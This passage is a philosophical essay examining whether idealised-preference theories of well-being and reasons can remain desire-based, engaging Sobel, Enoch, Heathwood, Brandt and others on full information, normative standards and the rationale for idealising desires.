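# Can idealised-preference theories stay desire-based? Full information, normative standards and coherence

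## What is an idealised-preference theory, and what makes it desire-based?

An idealised-preference theory holds that what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, depends on what she would want under specified ideal conditions, not on what she wants now. The usual ideal condition is better information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. If she would stop wanting the marriage once she understood this, the theory implies that it is not good for her, even if it is what she now wants most.

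John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges helped inspire idealised-preference theories. As Sobel reconstructs the test, if someone fully acquainted with two options intrinsically prefers one of them, moral considerations aside, then that option does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of the two. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls, R. M. Hare and the economist John Harsanyi all developed or endorsed accounts of this kind.

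People who hold such theories mostly take them to be desire-based (or "subjectivist"), meaning that things are good for a person, or give her reasons, because she has suitable desires for them. That classification is open to doubt. A theory that idealises very little has to count cruel, self-destructive and pointless desires along with the rest. Idealising a great deal can exclude them, but the theory may then amount to a list of good things plus an account of how an ideal person would want them. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a stable position in between.

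### From actual to idealised desires

Philosophers in this debate use "desire" broadly. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) uses it as a technical term for any favouring attitude that, unlike a belief, cannot be true or false, such as liking, loving or wanting. A preference is a desire for one option over another.

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, shows why the difference matters with a skier who wants snow in the mountains purely for the sake of a coming trip. She has to cancel, the snow falls anyway, and it does her no good. Most desire theorists therefore count only intrinsic desires. (Heathwood suspects that this has a cost. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card seems to gain something when they arrive, though he may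 want them only as a means.)

Restricting the theory to intrinsic desires does not solve the problem of ignorance. Suppose a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so his desire still counts. The standard remedy, in Heathwood's account, is to move from actual to idealised desires by asking what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. Those include facts about cherries, his immune system and the taste of the pie, but not facts about which things are worth having.

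A theorist can decline to idealise desires. An actual-desire theory counts people's desires as they are, and Heathwood has argued that such a theory can handle the pie example, because eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, such as the desire not to feel sick.

### The schema

Stripped of detail, idealised-preference theories share a form:

> X is good for A if and only if, and because, A would want X under condition C.

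"Want" here means want for its own sake, and C stands for conditions that each theorist specifies. C is usually full information, which means knowing and vividly grasping every fact relevant to a choice. Other candidates are calm, consistency, a powerful imagination, or being the sort of person A herself wishes she were. If C is A's actual circumstances, the theory is an actual-desire theory.

An idealised A might want X even if X would not benefit the actual A. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's point that he might well want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, while his palate is untrained, would do him no favour. The standard response is to ask what the idealised A would want for the actual A. The idealised self then becomes a kind of adviser who started out as A but knows everything about her situation.

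"Good for A" can also mean different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. A theorist may offer the schema as an account of A's well-being, meaning what makes her life go better for her, or as an account of her reasons for action. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* treats these as distinct theories. Some philosophers want a still wider account of value relative to a person, which covers everything worth pursuing from her standpoint, whether or not she benefits from it.

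An objection to one of these need not apply to the others. In a case of Derek Parfit's, which Heathwood retells, Parfit meets a stranger with what everyone believes is a fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never hears that the stranger later recovers. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so the case is a problem for an unrestricted desire theory of well-being. It doesn't count against a desire theory of reasons, since Parfit's sympathy plausibly does give him a reason to help the stranger if he can.

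Self-sacrifice is a similar case. Mark Overvold argued that desire theories of well-being make it impossible, because a voluntary act is the one the agent most wants to do. If she is also well informed, the theory implies that the act is best for her, so she has sacrificed nothing. This isn't a problem for a desire theory of reasons, which holds only that the agent had most reason to do what she most wanted on full information. That may well have been to give up her own good for someone else's.

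Sobel thinks a sensible subjectivist should concede that nobody's attitudes determine what is morally right, and should defend subjectivism about well-being and reasons instead.

### Grounding and tracking

Desires track value if they only indicate what is valuable independently of them, and they ground value if they make things valuable. A dog's ears that go up whenever its owner's car turns into the street track the car but do not make it arrive. When the chair of a meeting declares it closed, the declaration makes it closed. Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, describes grounding as an asymmetrical relation that gives a metaphysical explanation and not merely an epistemic one. It concerns why something is valuable, rather than how anyone might find out.

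This is why the schema needs the words "and because". Suppose that friendship is valuable whatever anyone wants, that full information includes this fact, and that everybody who grasps it comes to want friendship. Then friendship is good for A if and only if A would want it when fully informed. But here A's informed self wants friendship because it is good, whereas a desire-based theorist believes that friendship is good for A because A's informed self wants it. The point goes back to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Sobel says explicitly that even perfect covariation between desire and benefit does not make a theory subjectivist.

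Adding "because" is not enough to make a theory desire-based, since theories of other kinds use the same form. Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, states hedonism as the view that a thing is basically good for you if and only if, and because, it is a pleasure that you experience. Even a theory that puts a desire after the "because" may not be desire-based. Suppose someone believes that some things are beautiful regardless of anyone's taste, and that loving a beautiful thing adds value to a life, but only when the thing merits the love. This explanation includes a favouring attitude, but Sobel puts the view on Socrates' side of the question, because the attitudes can generate value only by responding properly to value that was already there. For him, a view belongs on the other side if it lets an attitude generate value even where nothing about its object calls for that attitude,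 as when someone simply likes flannel pyjamas better than cotton ones. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, use this idea to define subjectivism by the role it gives to "warrantless attitudes" in grounding well-being.

### Three tests

These points yield three tests for whether an idealised-preference theory is desire-based.

1. Grounding: A's desires under C make things good for her, including desires that nothing about their objects requires her to have.
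2. Variation: people who start with different desires can end up with different goods.
3. Independence: condition C does not presuppose facts about what is good.

The variation test is the least firm of these. In 2009 Sobel built it into his definition, on which the attitudes that ground a person's good are "rationally contingent", meaning that reason alone does not dictate them. But in 2017 he allowed that some Kantians may count as subjectivists who happen to believe that the idealised concerns of all possible agents would converge on being moral, though he finds such convergence unlikely. The test is still useful because, if every possible person would arrive at the same wants whatever she began with, it becomes hard to say what her own desires contributed.

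Attempts to improve the ideal adviser can fail the independence test. An adviser who knows everything about A might despise her for her ignorance and wish her ill. The obvious fix is to stipulate that the adviser is benevolent and aims only at A's well-being. Heathwood objects that this looks viciously circular. He seems right, because the theory then defines what is good for A as whatever someone who wants what is good for A would want for her, so one must already know what is good for A to apply it.

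A theory can pass all three tests, and so count as desire-based, without being plausible. Sobel mentions views that privilege what a person wants on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin. None of these conditions presupposes that some things are worthier of desire than others. But they have no connection with what the person really cares about, and Sobel also requires an idealisation to reveal her genuine concerns.

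### Harriet, Hugo and the dilemma

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a woman called Harriet who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and who wishes she didn't. Her wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one of her own desires. Now imagine Hugo, who has the same desire about a colleague but has examined it and endorses it. Suppose also that both desires are intrinsic, so neither Harriet nor Hugo wants the suffering as a means to promotion. Suppose too that neither has a false belief about the colleague that learning the truth would correct, such as a belief in a theft that never happened.

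Even Harriet's case is difficult for a desire-based theorist, although she has already disowned her desire. Sobel points out that subjectivists have not usually required a further desire to ratify a desire before it can ground a reason. If no ratification is needed, Harriet's malice counts until someone explains why her wish to be rid of it should outrank it. Hugo's case is harder because he has no such wish.

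A theorist faces a dilemma over what to put into C, and her choice determines what she can do about Hugo. In the argument below, a "bad desire" is one that seems not to deserve weight because it is cruel, self-destructive or pointless. A "non-normative condition" is one stated without terms such as "good", "reasonable" or "ought".

1. Every idealised-preference theory has a condition C that settles which desires count.
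2. Either C is a non-normative condition, or C includes a normative standard.
3. If C is a non-normative condition, then some possible person's bad desires survive it.
4. If C includes a normative standard that removes all bad desires, then the standard, and not anyone's desires, settles what is good, and the theory is not desire-based.
5. So no idealised-preference theory both removes all bad desires and remains desire-based.

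Heathwood considers the desires to torture kittens and to break crockery while drunk, and Rawls's example of a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. He finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must extinguish such desires in every case. He also reports the suspicion that theorists who expect it to do so have built the removal of unworthy desires into the idealisation without saying so, which would require some things to be good independently of desire.

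A theorist can accept this conclusion and let Hugo's desire count, so it is not a refutation by itself. Heathwood notes that the theorist can still condemn the desire on moral grounds while granting that its satisfaction benefits Hugo. This is easier to say about well-being than about reasons, but the two are connected. If the colleague's suffering would benefit Hugo, and if the fact that an act would benefit someone is always a reason to do it, then there is a reason to make the colleague suffer. Anyone who grants the benefit has to accept that reason or deny that benefiting someone is always a reason to act.

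### Three senses of "normative standard"

Premise 4 looks stronger than it is, because "normative standard" covers different things.

A substantive standard evaluates a desire by its object. "Cruelty is not worth wanting", for example, would rule out Hugo's desire whatever he cares about. It also presupposes a fact about what is worth having, so it fails the independence test. Sobel draws the same distinction when he says that a subjectivist may not use idealisations that require a person to desire what is worthy of desire regardless of her motivations. Premise 4 is close to obvious for standards of this sort.

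Procedural standards judge how desires are formed or combined, whatever they are for. Coherence is the standard example. Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* describes coherence requirements as requirements about how a person's attitudes fit together. A rule against preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea does not favour any drink. Since such a rule implies nothing about what is worth wanting, premise 4 does not follow from the independence test here. A defender of premise 4 would have to show that the rule covertly favours some objects of desire, or that its authority over a person who does not care about coherence must come from something other than her desires. The opposite worry is that the rule is harmless because it is weak. Nothing said so far about Hugo suggests that he is inconsistent, so he may already satisfy the rule.

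Another kind of standard is one that the person herself accepts. Harriet may hold that one ought not to want other people to suffer. That standard has substantive content, but its place in the theory might depend entirely on her accepting it, and her acceptance is an attitude of hers. Someone with different attitudes would be subject to a different standard, as the variation test allows. To defend premise 4 here, a critic has to argue that accepting a standard is different from desiring, or that nothing in a desire-based theory explains why this attitude should overrule the rest. This approach also restores Hugo's desire, unless he too accepts a standard that condemns it.

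Full information is hard to classify in this scheme. It is the standard example of a non-normative condition, yet Sobel lists accurate forecasts alongside coherence among the procedural idealisations. Both descriptions can be right, because the condition contains no normative terms but the decision to privilege it rests on a view about which desires deserve authority. Dorsey complains that critics and defenders alike have missed how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. A theorist could keep every normative word out of C and still need to explain why she chose that C, or any C at all, over the desires people already have. David Enoch has pressed idealisers for this explanation.

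## Why should a desire-based theory look beyond the desires people have?

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man wants to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it. Williams held that a person's reasons depend on his "subjective motivational set", which includes his desires, loyalties and projects, yet he thought it obvious that this man has no reason to drink the petrol. The doomed marriage is a similar case, since what the woman most wants would do her no good. Sobel also describes the converse case, in which someone has never tried pineapple and has no desire to, but would love the taste. Eating some could still benefit her, despite her lack of desire.

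These cases call for different corrections. The drinker needs one true belief, and his desire for gin can stay. The woman has to lose a desire, perhaps for something she wants for its own sake. The pineapple case is stranger, because the theory has to give weight to a desire that nobody has. Explaining the first correction doesn't yet explain the other two.

### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that desire-based theorists have no good explanation for looking beyond people's actual desires. He aimed this argument at every theory on which facts about well-being, reasons or morality depend on people's responses under ideal conditions. As Sobel reconstructs the argument, desire-based theorists have a natural rationale for counting actual desires, but the resulting theory gets far too many cases wrong. Idealising gets more cases right, but the only good rationales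 for it require the theorist to give up the idea that desires ground value.

In Enoch's example, someone who uses a watch to tell the time can make it more reliable by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned. Those improvements make sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and she would have no such reason to charge the battery. Enoch thinks the same holds for desires. Someone who believes that desires only track value has an obvious reason to prefer informed desires, because they are more likely to be accurate. A desire-based theorist can't use that reason, because she believes that the right desires make things valuable.

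A defender of idealising might say instead that it is justified because it gives the right verdicts. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that it does, but replies that many different theories could in principle give the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He also thinks that idealisers adopt the idealisation only after noticing that actual desires give bad results, which makes it look ad hoc.

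David Lewis offers a third rationale, which appeals to how people ordinarily justify their judgements. Someone who is unsure whether a thing would be good for her tries to imagine it more fully, and people trust their desires most where they know the options best, as with food. Enoch accepts that this description may be accurate. But he thinks the best explanation of the practice is that people ordinarily take value to be independent of their desires, perhaps wrongly, and imagine things vividly because they think it helps them see what is valuable. If so, the practice supports tracking.

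Enoch admits one exception to his arguments, the revisionary theorist, who concedes that ordinary thought about value is confused and offers a replacement that keeps the parts worth keeping. She can appeal to the practice of consulting informed desires without accepting the belief in independent values that Enoch finds behind it. His official conclusion is therefore only that non-revisionary theories cannot justify their idealisations. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Peter Railton all offered their accounts in a revisionary spirit. But if people follow the practice because they hold that belief, a revisionist who drops the belief still has to explain why anyone should keep up the practice.

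### Wanting a thing as it is

In his 2009 reply, Sobel goes beyond that concession and offers a rationale that Enoch had not considered. He says that an idealised person does have facts to get right, but that they are non-normative facts about what an option would be like as part of her life, including how it would feel.

His example is a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the same flavour isn't always affected by the taste of toothpaste. These steps give her a more accurate impression of what eating each flavour is like. The testers can run the test double-blind, with no opinion about which flavour ought to win. So they can have a reason for preferring one procedure to another that doesn't depend on the result, without assuming that her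 favourite flavour is a fact independent of her liking it.

Sobel applies the same idea to desires in general. Someone whose desire rests on a poor forecast of an option wants the option as she falsely imagines it. He grants that the woman wants, in an ordinary sense, to marry her sweetheart. But the marriage she has in mind is unlike the one she would get, which is why she might say afterwards that it wasn't what she really wanted. If things are good for her because she wants them, it matters whether the marriage she would get is the one she wants. The watch analogy then fails, because we can say that information improves her understanding of the marriage without assuming that the marriage has a value for her to detect.

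This is a good answer to Enoch's question. Sobel also argues that idealisers can't have been rigging their theories to get verdicts they already believed, since it is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want. That seems less convincing, because a theorist may have no idea what such a person would choose for dinner and still feel confident that she wouldn't want to torture kittens.

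The rationale also limits what a theorist may put into condition C. It supports only what an accurate forecast requires, which may be less than full information. Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that her imagination be completely accurate. The rationale does not support making the ideal person kinder or more sensible than the actual one. Hugo may already forecast his colleague's suffering accurately, and if he does, his desire is by this standard as fully directed at its object as a desire can be. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this support if it cannot provide the forecast. He had earlier been one of the critics who doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to her.

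Sobel mentions another defence, in the spirit of Hume. On this view, the role of reason is to discover what is true, so a person whose desires take account of all the facts is as rational as information can make her, and it isn't arbitrary to listen to her more rational self. Sobel sets this defence aside because it doesn't seem to be what idealisers had in mind. If it were, it would be odd for Williams and Lewis to require so little information. Hallvard Lillehammer has objected that the defence relies on a normative notion, rationality. A theorist who wanted to explain value without presupposing normative notions would then have used one to justify her choice of C.

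Williams instead tried to base the authority of information on the person's own attitudes. He claimed that every rational deliberator has "a general interest in being factually informed". The drinker, presumably, does not want to be wrong about what is in the bottle. Sobel criticised this justification in a 2001 paper, and it does look vulnerable. Plenty of people would rather not know some things. If Williams meant that they would have the interest if they were rational, then the interest is a requirement of rationality and need not be among their desires. Even if someone does badly want to be informed, that is one desire among many, and it is unclear why it should decide whether the others count. The same problem came up over Harriet's wish to be rid of her malice.

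### Are actual desires the default?

Enoch's charge that idealising is a mere patch depends on the claim that a desire-based theorist ought to start from actual desires and depart from them only when forced to. He grants that if the motivation for desire-based theories were neutral between actual and idealised desires, getting more cases right would be reason enough to idealise.

Enoch argues that idealisation isn't neutral. Railton was motivated by the thought that a person's good must be able to engage her, because it would be "intolerably alienated" to think that something could be good for her without appealing to her. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be capable of explaining what she does. Enoch takes both of them to be talking about the person as she is. A hypothetical adviser's enthusiasm for opera doesn't engage someone who finds opera boring.

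Sobel replies that Railton and Williams never meant anything so strict. Suppose someone would like butter pecan ice cream if she tried it. The ice cream already suits her, even though she doesn't yet want it, and a parent who tells her to try it because she might like it isn't imposing an alien good. Sobel adds that only a very strange person would refuse to ask locals about restaurants because she doesn't yet have the desires their answers would give her. Williams required that a reason be able to motivate a person who deliberates soundly. If a reason had to motivate her as she is, nobody could fail to act on her reasons through irrationality or ignorance.

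The default view also has trouble with alienation. According to Sobel, Enoch thinks that a desire-based theorist should begin by counting every actual desire, even if it is uninformed or the person doesn't endorse it. That includes Harriet's malicious desire. But a theory seems to alienate Harriet from her own good if it counts something she wishes she didn't want as part of that good. Sobel seems right about this, and it removes the main attraction of Enoch's default. It doesn't follow that informed desires are always better in this respect. Sobel says only that people are *typically* not alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more, and someone might still find her well-informed self's desires foreign.

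### Correcting means or changing ends

A sceptic could accept the ice cream example but say that it concerns only means. The taster always wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and she learns from the test which one that is. The man with the bottle never wanted petrol for its own sake. On this view, information helps people get what they intrinsically want, but has no authority to change those intrinsic desires.

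Sobel considers this objection, which he credits to a referee, but he mostly responds that Enoch can't use it. Enoch had also put his question to Donald Hubin, whose theory of reasons counts only actual intrinsic desires, asking why those desires should count and the others not. If Enoch thinks that even the restriction to intrinsic desires needs a special defence, he can't assume that correcting means needs none. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but other critics can accept the distinction, so the objection still needs an answer.

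The marriage is a better test than ice cream. If the woman wants to marry because she thinks it will give her a happy life, the sceptic is right that she has made a mistake about means. If she wants to be married to this man for its own sake, her desire may still depend on a false belief about how they would live together. That would undermine the desire, even though she doesn't want the marriage as a means to anything else. Sobel's argument applies here, and it justifies more than the sceptic allows. But if she wants to be married to him however badly they would get on, she has made no mistake about what she wants, and information gives no reason to discount the desire.

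It is much less clear that the argument justifies adding new intrinsic desires. Sobel writes of desires that accurate information would sustain or create, but his explanation of what people "really want" fits sustained desires far better. The person who has never tried pineapple has no desire for it that could be aimed at a false picture. She may like pleasant tastes, but that only makes pineapple a means to something she already likes. Suppose a woman has never thought about the village her grandparents left, but would come to care about its survival for its own sake if she knew vividly what life there was like. Does its survival already matter from her point of view? Sobel might say that it suits her, as butter pecan suits someone who hasn't tried it. This is a different and riskier argument, because vivid acquaintance with almost anything might create a new concern, and it is doubtful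 that all such concerns were already hers in any sense.

So the perfect forecast gives a desire-based theorist a good reason to subtract desires that rest on mistakes, but she needs a further reason to add desires that the person doesn't have.

### Other answers to Enoch

Dorsey thinks that desire-based theories do require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most of their supporters suppose. He separates the part of a theory that connects a person's good to what she values from the part that explains what it is for her to value something. If the idealisation goes into the first part, the woman's good depends on what a better-informed version of her would value, and Enoch can ask why her own values don't settle the matter. If it goes into the second, her good depends on what she values now, but whether she values something depends partly on how she would respond if she fully considered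 the ways it might turn out. Similarly, a glass is fragile now because of what would happen if someone dropped it. The theory also requires her attitudes to be minimally coherent, because it can be unclear what a person with conflicting attitudes values.

This answers the complaint about substituting one person's desires for another's. But it relies on a surprising account of valuing, since most people would say that the woman does value the marriage and is making a mistake. The account also fits the pineapple case poorly, because someone who has never thought about pineapple doesn't seem to value it already.

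In *Normative reasons*, Jurjako compares reasons with colours. Suppose that being red consists in looking red to people. A white wall under a red lamp looks red but is still white, because its colour depends on how it looks to normal observers in decent light. A theory can therefore make a property depend on responses and still distinguish how things seem from how they are. Jurjako argues that theories of reasons which can draw this distinction can answer Enoch. One can add that ordinary talk about value may presuppose only that people sometimes get things wrong. If so, Enoch was too quick to infer from it a belief in independent values.

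The analogy shows that idealising and response-dependence are compatible, which is part of what Enoch disputes. It is less useful for choosing the ideal conditions. People learn colour words and settle arguments about paint in daylight with ordinary eyesight, so preferring those conditions needs little argument. That reason doesn't extend to full information, which nobody has ever had.

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen holds that people idealise because acting on their immediate attitudes causes practical problems, a view he finds in Hume and Adam Smith. People learn to discount their responses in some circumstances and rely on them in others, and so come to treat certain points of view as authoritative. They can do this without assuming that those points of view reveal truths about value that already exist. Different problems call for different ideals, so an impartial spectator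 may suit morality and an expert critic may suit art.

In the case of well-being, the problem would presumably be that people get what they want and then regret it. A desire-based theorist can welcome this explanation, since what counts as a problem can itself depend on what people care about. But it seems to explain only why it is wise to consult one's informed desires, and someone who believes in independent values can agree with that. To conclude that informed desires *make* things good, one must also accept that being good is nothing more than being approved of from the point of view that solves the problem.

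Enoch continues the dispute with Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He starts from the fact that philosophers who make normative facts depend on our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. Even if Sobel is right about the mismatch between uninformed desires and their objects, one can still ask what justifies that privilege. Informed desires may be better specimens of desire, but why should only the better specimens make things valuable? Sobel's view implies that the step from one to the other is small, because a theory on which wanting X makes X good must first establish that the person wants X. That is plausible when the misunderstanding is gross, as with the marriage. But nearly every desire involves some misunderstanding of its object, and people can want their own spouses and careers without an accurate picture of either.

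### The case for actual desires

Enoch treats it as obvious that a theory which counts actual desires will get too many cases wrong. Other philosophers disagree, including several desire theorists who think idealising was a mistake.

Mark Murphy argued in 1999 that desire theories of welfare should drop idealisation, against what he took to be a nearly universal assumption that a defensible desire theory must appeal to better information. He argued that idealised theories face serious objections, and that the considerations philosophers offer in favour of idealising don't give adequate reason to do it. On his simple theory, a person's deep, actual desires are beyond criticism as far as her own welfare is concerned, whatever they are.

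Hubin's theory of reasons, which appeals only to actual desires, can handle more cases than one might expect. The drinker has an intrinsic desire that gin might satisfy, and none that petrol would, so he has no reason to drink the petrol. His ignorance about the bottle makes no difference to what he ultimately wants. Similarly, when someone gets what she thought she wanted and feels let down, Hubin can say that her disappointment is evidence that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. The disappointment does not constitute the lack of a desire, so the theory never has to count merely hypothetical desires. Sobel concedes that this makes actual-desire theories much more palatable, and perhaps as good at getting cases right as idealised ones.

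Hubin must accept that people can be badly wrong about their own intrinsic desires. The woman would insist that she wants this marriage for its own sake, and he may have to tell her that she really wants something she expects it to bring. Sometimes he will be right, but if she does have the intrinsic desire, he has to accept that it gives her a reason to go ahead. He also has to answer Enoch's question about why intrinsic desires are special. The obvious answer is that a person wants a means only for the sake of its end, so a desire for a means has no authority of its own. Enoch may want more than that, but this answer seems at least as natural as any that idealisers can offer.

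Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, also rejects idealising, but selects differently among actual desires. In one sense of "want", a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In a stronger sense, she wants only what genuinely attracts her. Heathwood thinks only desires in the stronger sense matter to well-being.

Heathwood's smoker example shows how a theory can exclude a desire without appealing to information. A man resolves to quit, and for a month he resists almost constant cravings because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. In one variant, he dies at the end of the month from an unrelated brain aneurysm. He did what he most wanted throughout, and it did him no good. An idealiser can say that he might not have wanted to abstain if he had known he was about to die. Heathwood would exclude the desire to abstain even if the man had made no mistake,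 because it moved him to act although abstaining did not appeal to him.

This explanation has an advantage over the idealiser's. In the original story, the man survives, his beliefs are true, and he gets what he most wants at every moment of the month of quitting, yet the month is bad for him. The distinction between attraction and mere motivation can explain why, whereas more information can't, because it wouldn't change what he wanted. But Heathwood must accept that genuine attraction counts even when it rests on a mistake. If the marriage genuinely appeals to the woman, he has to attribute the harm to what happens later, as he did with the man who ate the cherry pie.

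Eden Lin argues that subjectivists can capture what seemed attractive about idealising without idealising. On his view, Same World Subjectivism, what is good for a person in a possible life depends on the attitudes she has in that life. She likes pineapple in a life in which she eats it, and comes to dislike being married to her sweetheart in a life in which she marries him. We compare her options by asking how she would feel about each if she took it, without appealing to an ideally informed version of her. This handles the pineapple case without the wish for pleasant tastes that Hubin had to rely on.

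The difficulty is that an option can shape the attitudes used to evaluate it under the theory. Heathwood discusses Parfit's case in which someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once, and neither the desire nor the dose will be pleasant or painful. The drug would give you hundreds of extra satisfied desires, but it is hard to believe that it would make your life better for you. Lin could exclude these desires by borrowing something like Heathwood's notion of attraction. That wouldn't help with a woman who joins a cult and comes to adore its leader, since her adoration is clearly genuine attraction.

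Oppression can have the same effect. People sometimes adjust what they want to a situation that offers them very little, and this is one of the standard reasons for idealising. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Stéphane Lemaire argues that it is a mistake to appeal to autonomy, or any other ideal condition, to erase or replace these people's attitudes.

Lemaire's general case for actual desires is probably the most uncompromising. He describes a young man who desperately wants to become a philosopher but is badly mistaken about what the career involves, and who gets annoyed when anyone tries to correct him. If he could take in the facts, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead. At present, activism doesn't appeal to him. So if a theory counts activism as good for him, his good includes something that doesn't engage him, which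 was Railton's complaint against theories that ignore desire. Lemaire's second requirement is that what matters to a person must count as part of his good, even if it will disappoint him, because otherwise we could treat his enthusiasm as worthless. Any theory on which the philosophical career has no value for the young man violates this requirement, including Sobel's and Dorsey's.

His further argument doesn't depend on worries about paternalism. Part of what is good about learning to taste wine is being surprised and going off wines one liked at first, and part of what is good about the start of a love affair is that the lovers don't know each other well. If we assess these things from the standpoint of someone who already knows everything about them, we leave out some of what made them good. This is a problem for a crude idealised theory. A more careful theory can appeal to what the informed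 self would want for the person while he is still ignorant, and the informed self might well want him to make his own discoveries.

Unlike Murphy, Lemaire thinks that actual desires can be criticised. He says that an uninformed desire makes its object good but is still a worse desire to have, because it is likely to lead to disappointment. Incoherent desires are worse because they interfere with each other. And since people's desires change, a friend can weigh the young man's present good against his probable future goods, and may conclude that it would be better to let him find out what the job is like. Lemaire openly accepts that the philosophical career is good for the young man now, and that an addict's drug is to some extent good for the addict, though it may be bad for him on balance.

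The weak point is the requirement that whatever matters to a person must be part of his good. Lemaire considers the reply that we should take the young man's enthusiasm seriously out of respect for him. He answers that it is hard to see why respect would require us to take account of something that isn't good for him. But people often respect choices that aren't good for the person making them. In an example from Heathwood, you want the last slice of pizza but pretend to be full and let your friend have it, because you think this is the selfless thing to do. You end up worse off, and a friend who saw through the lie might still respect your choice. If we can respect self-sacrifice, we can also respect the young man's mistaken ambition, and a theorist can condemn highhanded treatment of him without saying that the career would be good for him.

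None of these theories gives Hugo's desire less weight than Sobel's theory does. The desire is intrinsic, so Hubin and Murphy count it. If the prospect genuinely appeals to him, Heathwood counts the desire too, and so does Lin, provided Hugo would still be pleased when the suffering came. Lemaire counts it even if it turns out to be uninformed or incoherent. An idealiser who relies only on the perfect forecast has to hope that Hugo has not yet taken in something about the colleague's suffering.

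## How is full information supposed to correct desires?

Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis each described a procedure that uses information to correct desires without relying on any normative standard. The procedures differ in how much a person has to know and in which of her resulting attitudes count.

### Sidgwick's forecast

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick begins with Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. He narrows this to what someone desires for himself and for its own sake, and looks for cases where it fails. A man may want champagne that is sure to disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that his interest lies in reconciliation. Sidgwick thinks the man foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so they have too little influence on what he wants now. What he desires may also disappoint him once he has it, even apart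 from its effects.

Sidgwick asks what a person would desire if he had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like, and believed he could get it by his own efforts. The second condition is needed because prudent people learn not to want great wealth or perfect health when these are out of reach, but still think them just as good.

So far the account covers one desired thing at a time. To define a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick asks what that person would seek *now* if he foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and fully realised them in imagination. Sidgwick decides that never regretting the choice isn't enough, because some ways of living change people's desires for the worse, and someone who ends up living "the life of a contented pig" may have no regrets.

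The woman who joins a cult and comes to adore its leader presents the same difficulty. Sidgwick's test would judge the cult by her informed desires before she joins, but that helps only if she doesn't already have the cult's tastes. Someone who grew up in the cult would judge the forecast of her life by those tastes.

Sidgwick says that this ideal can be explained entirely in terms of fact, without any judgement of value or "dictate of Reason". But he prefers to treat the desire for one's own good as authoritative, which he thinks is closer to common sense, and he suggests defining that good as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason. Full-information theorists have adopted the factual account, though Sidgwick doubted that it was enough.

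### Brandt's therapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns against confusing it with any actual school of therapy. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person draws on the science of her day, other facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. She doesn't need to be omniscient, but she must represent the relevant information to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt rules out evaluative language, rewards, punishments and the influence of anyone's prestige, because any of them could introduce other people's values.

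An intrinsic desire counts as rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and as irrational if the treatment would remove it. Brandt proposed that philosophers could replace "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything worth keeping.

Brandt thought that repeatedly bringing a fact to mind could change a desire even when knowing the fact had not. He was relying on the psychology of learning, in which a response acquired by association can weaken if a person keeps meeting the thing without what used to accompany it. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was a child, and she still wants to avoid her neighbour's dog although she knows it is harmless. If she vividly reminds herself that it is harmless whenever she sees it, her aversion may fade, even though she has learned nothing new about dogs.

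Brandt also has to say which information is relevant. He can't say that a fact is relevant because it bears on whether something is worth wanting, since that would be a value judgement. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, argues that he is left with a circle: information is relevant if it causally affects a desire, and it causally affects the desire if it is relevant. She imagines wanting alcoholic oblivion despite having read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the reading has no effect on the desire, then on Brandt's view the damage to her liver is irrelevant to whether the desire is rational. (Velleman notes one restriction, that the information must have a specific effect on particular desires. Presumably a gloomy fact that dulled all of them equally wouldn't count.)

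Piper separates two readings of the procedure. A desire might survive it because the person can see that the desire is rational, or the desire might be rational simply because it survives. Brandt chose the second reading, as a desire-based theorist should. But he admitted that a desire learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish it then counts as rational, which he thought might surprise people.

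Sennett suggests that desires on which the therapy has no effect might be neither rational nor irrational. This seems a better description, because a desire's persistence is little evidence that the facts support it. But it would be awkward for Brandt, because the facts about peppermint would probably neither strengthen nor weaken someone's liking for it. Her liking would then be neither rational nor irrational, and peppermint would no longer count as good for her.

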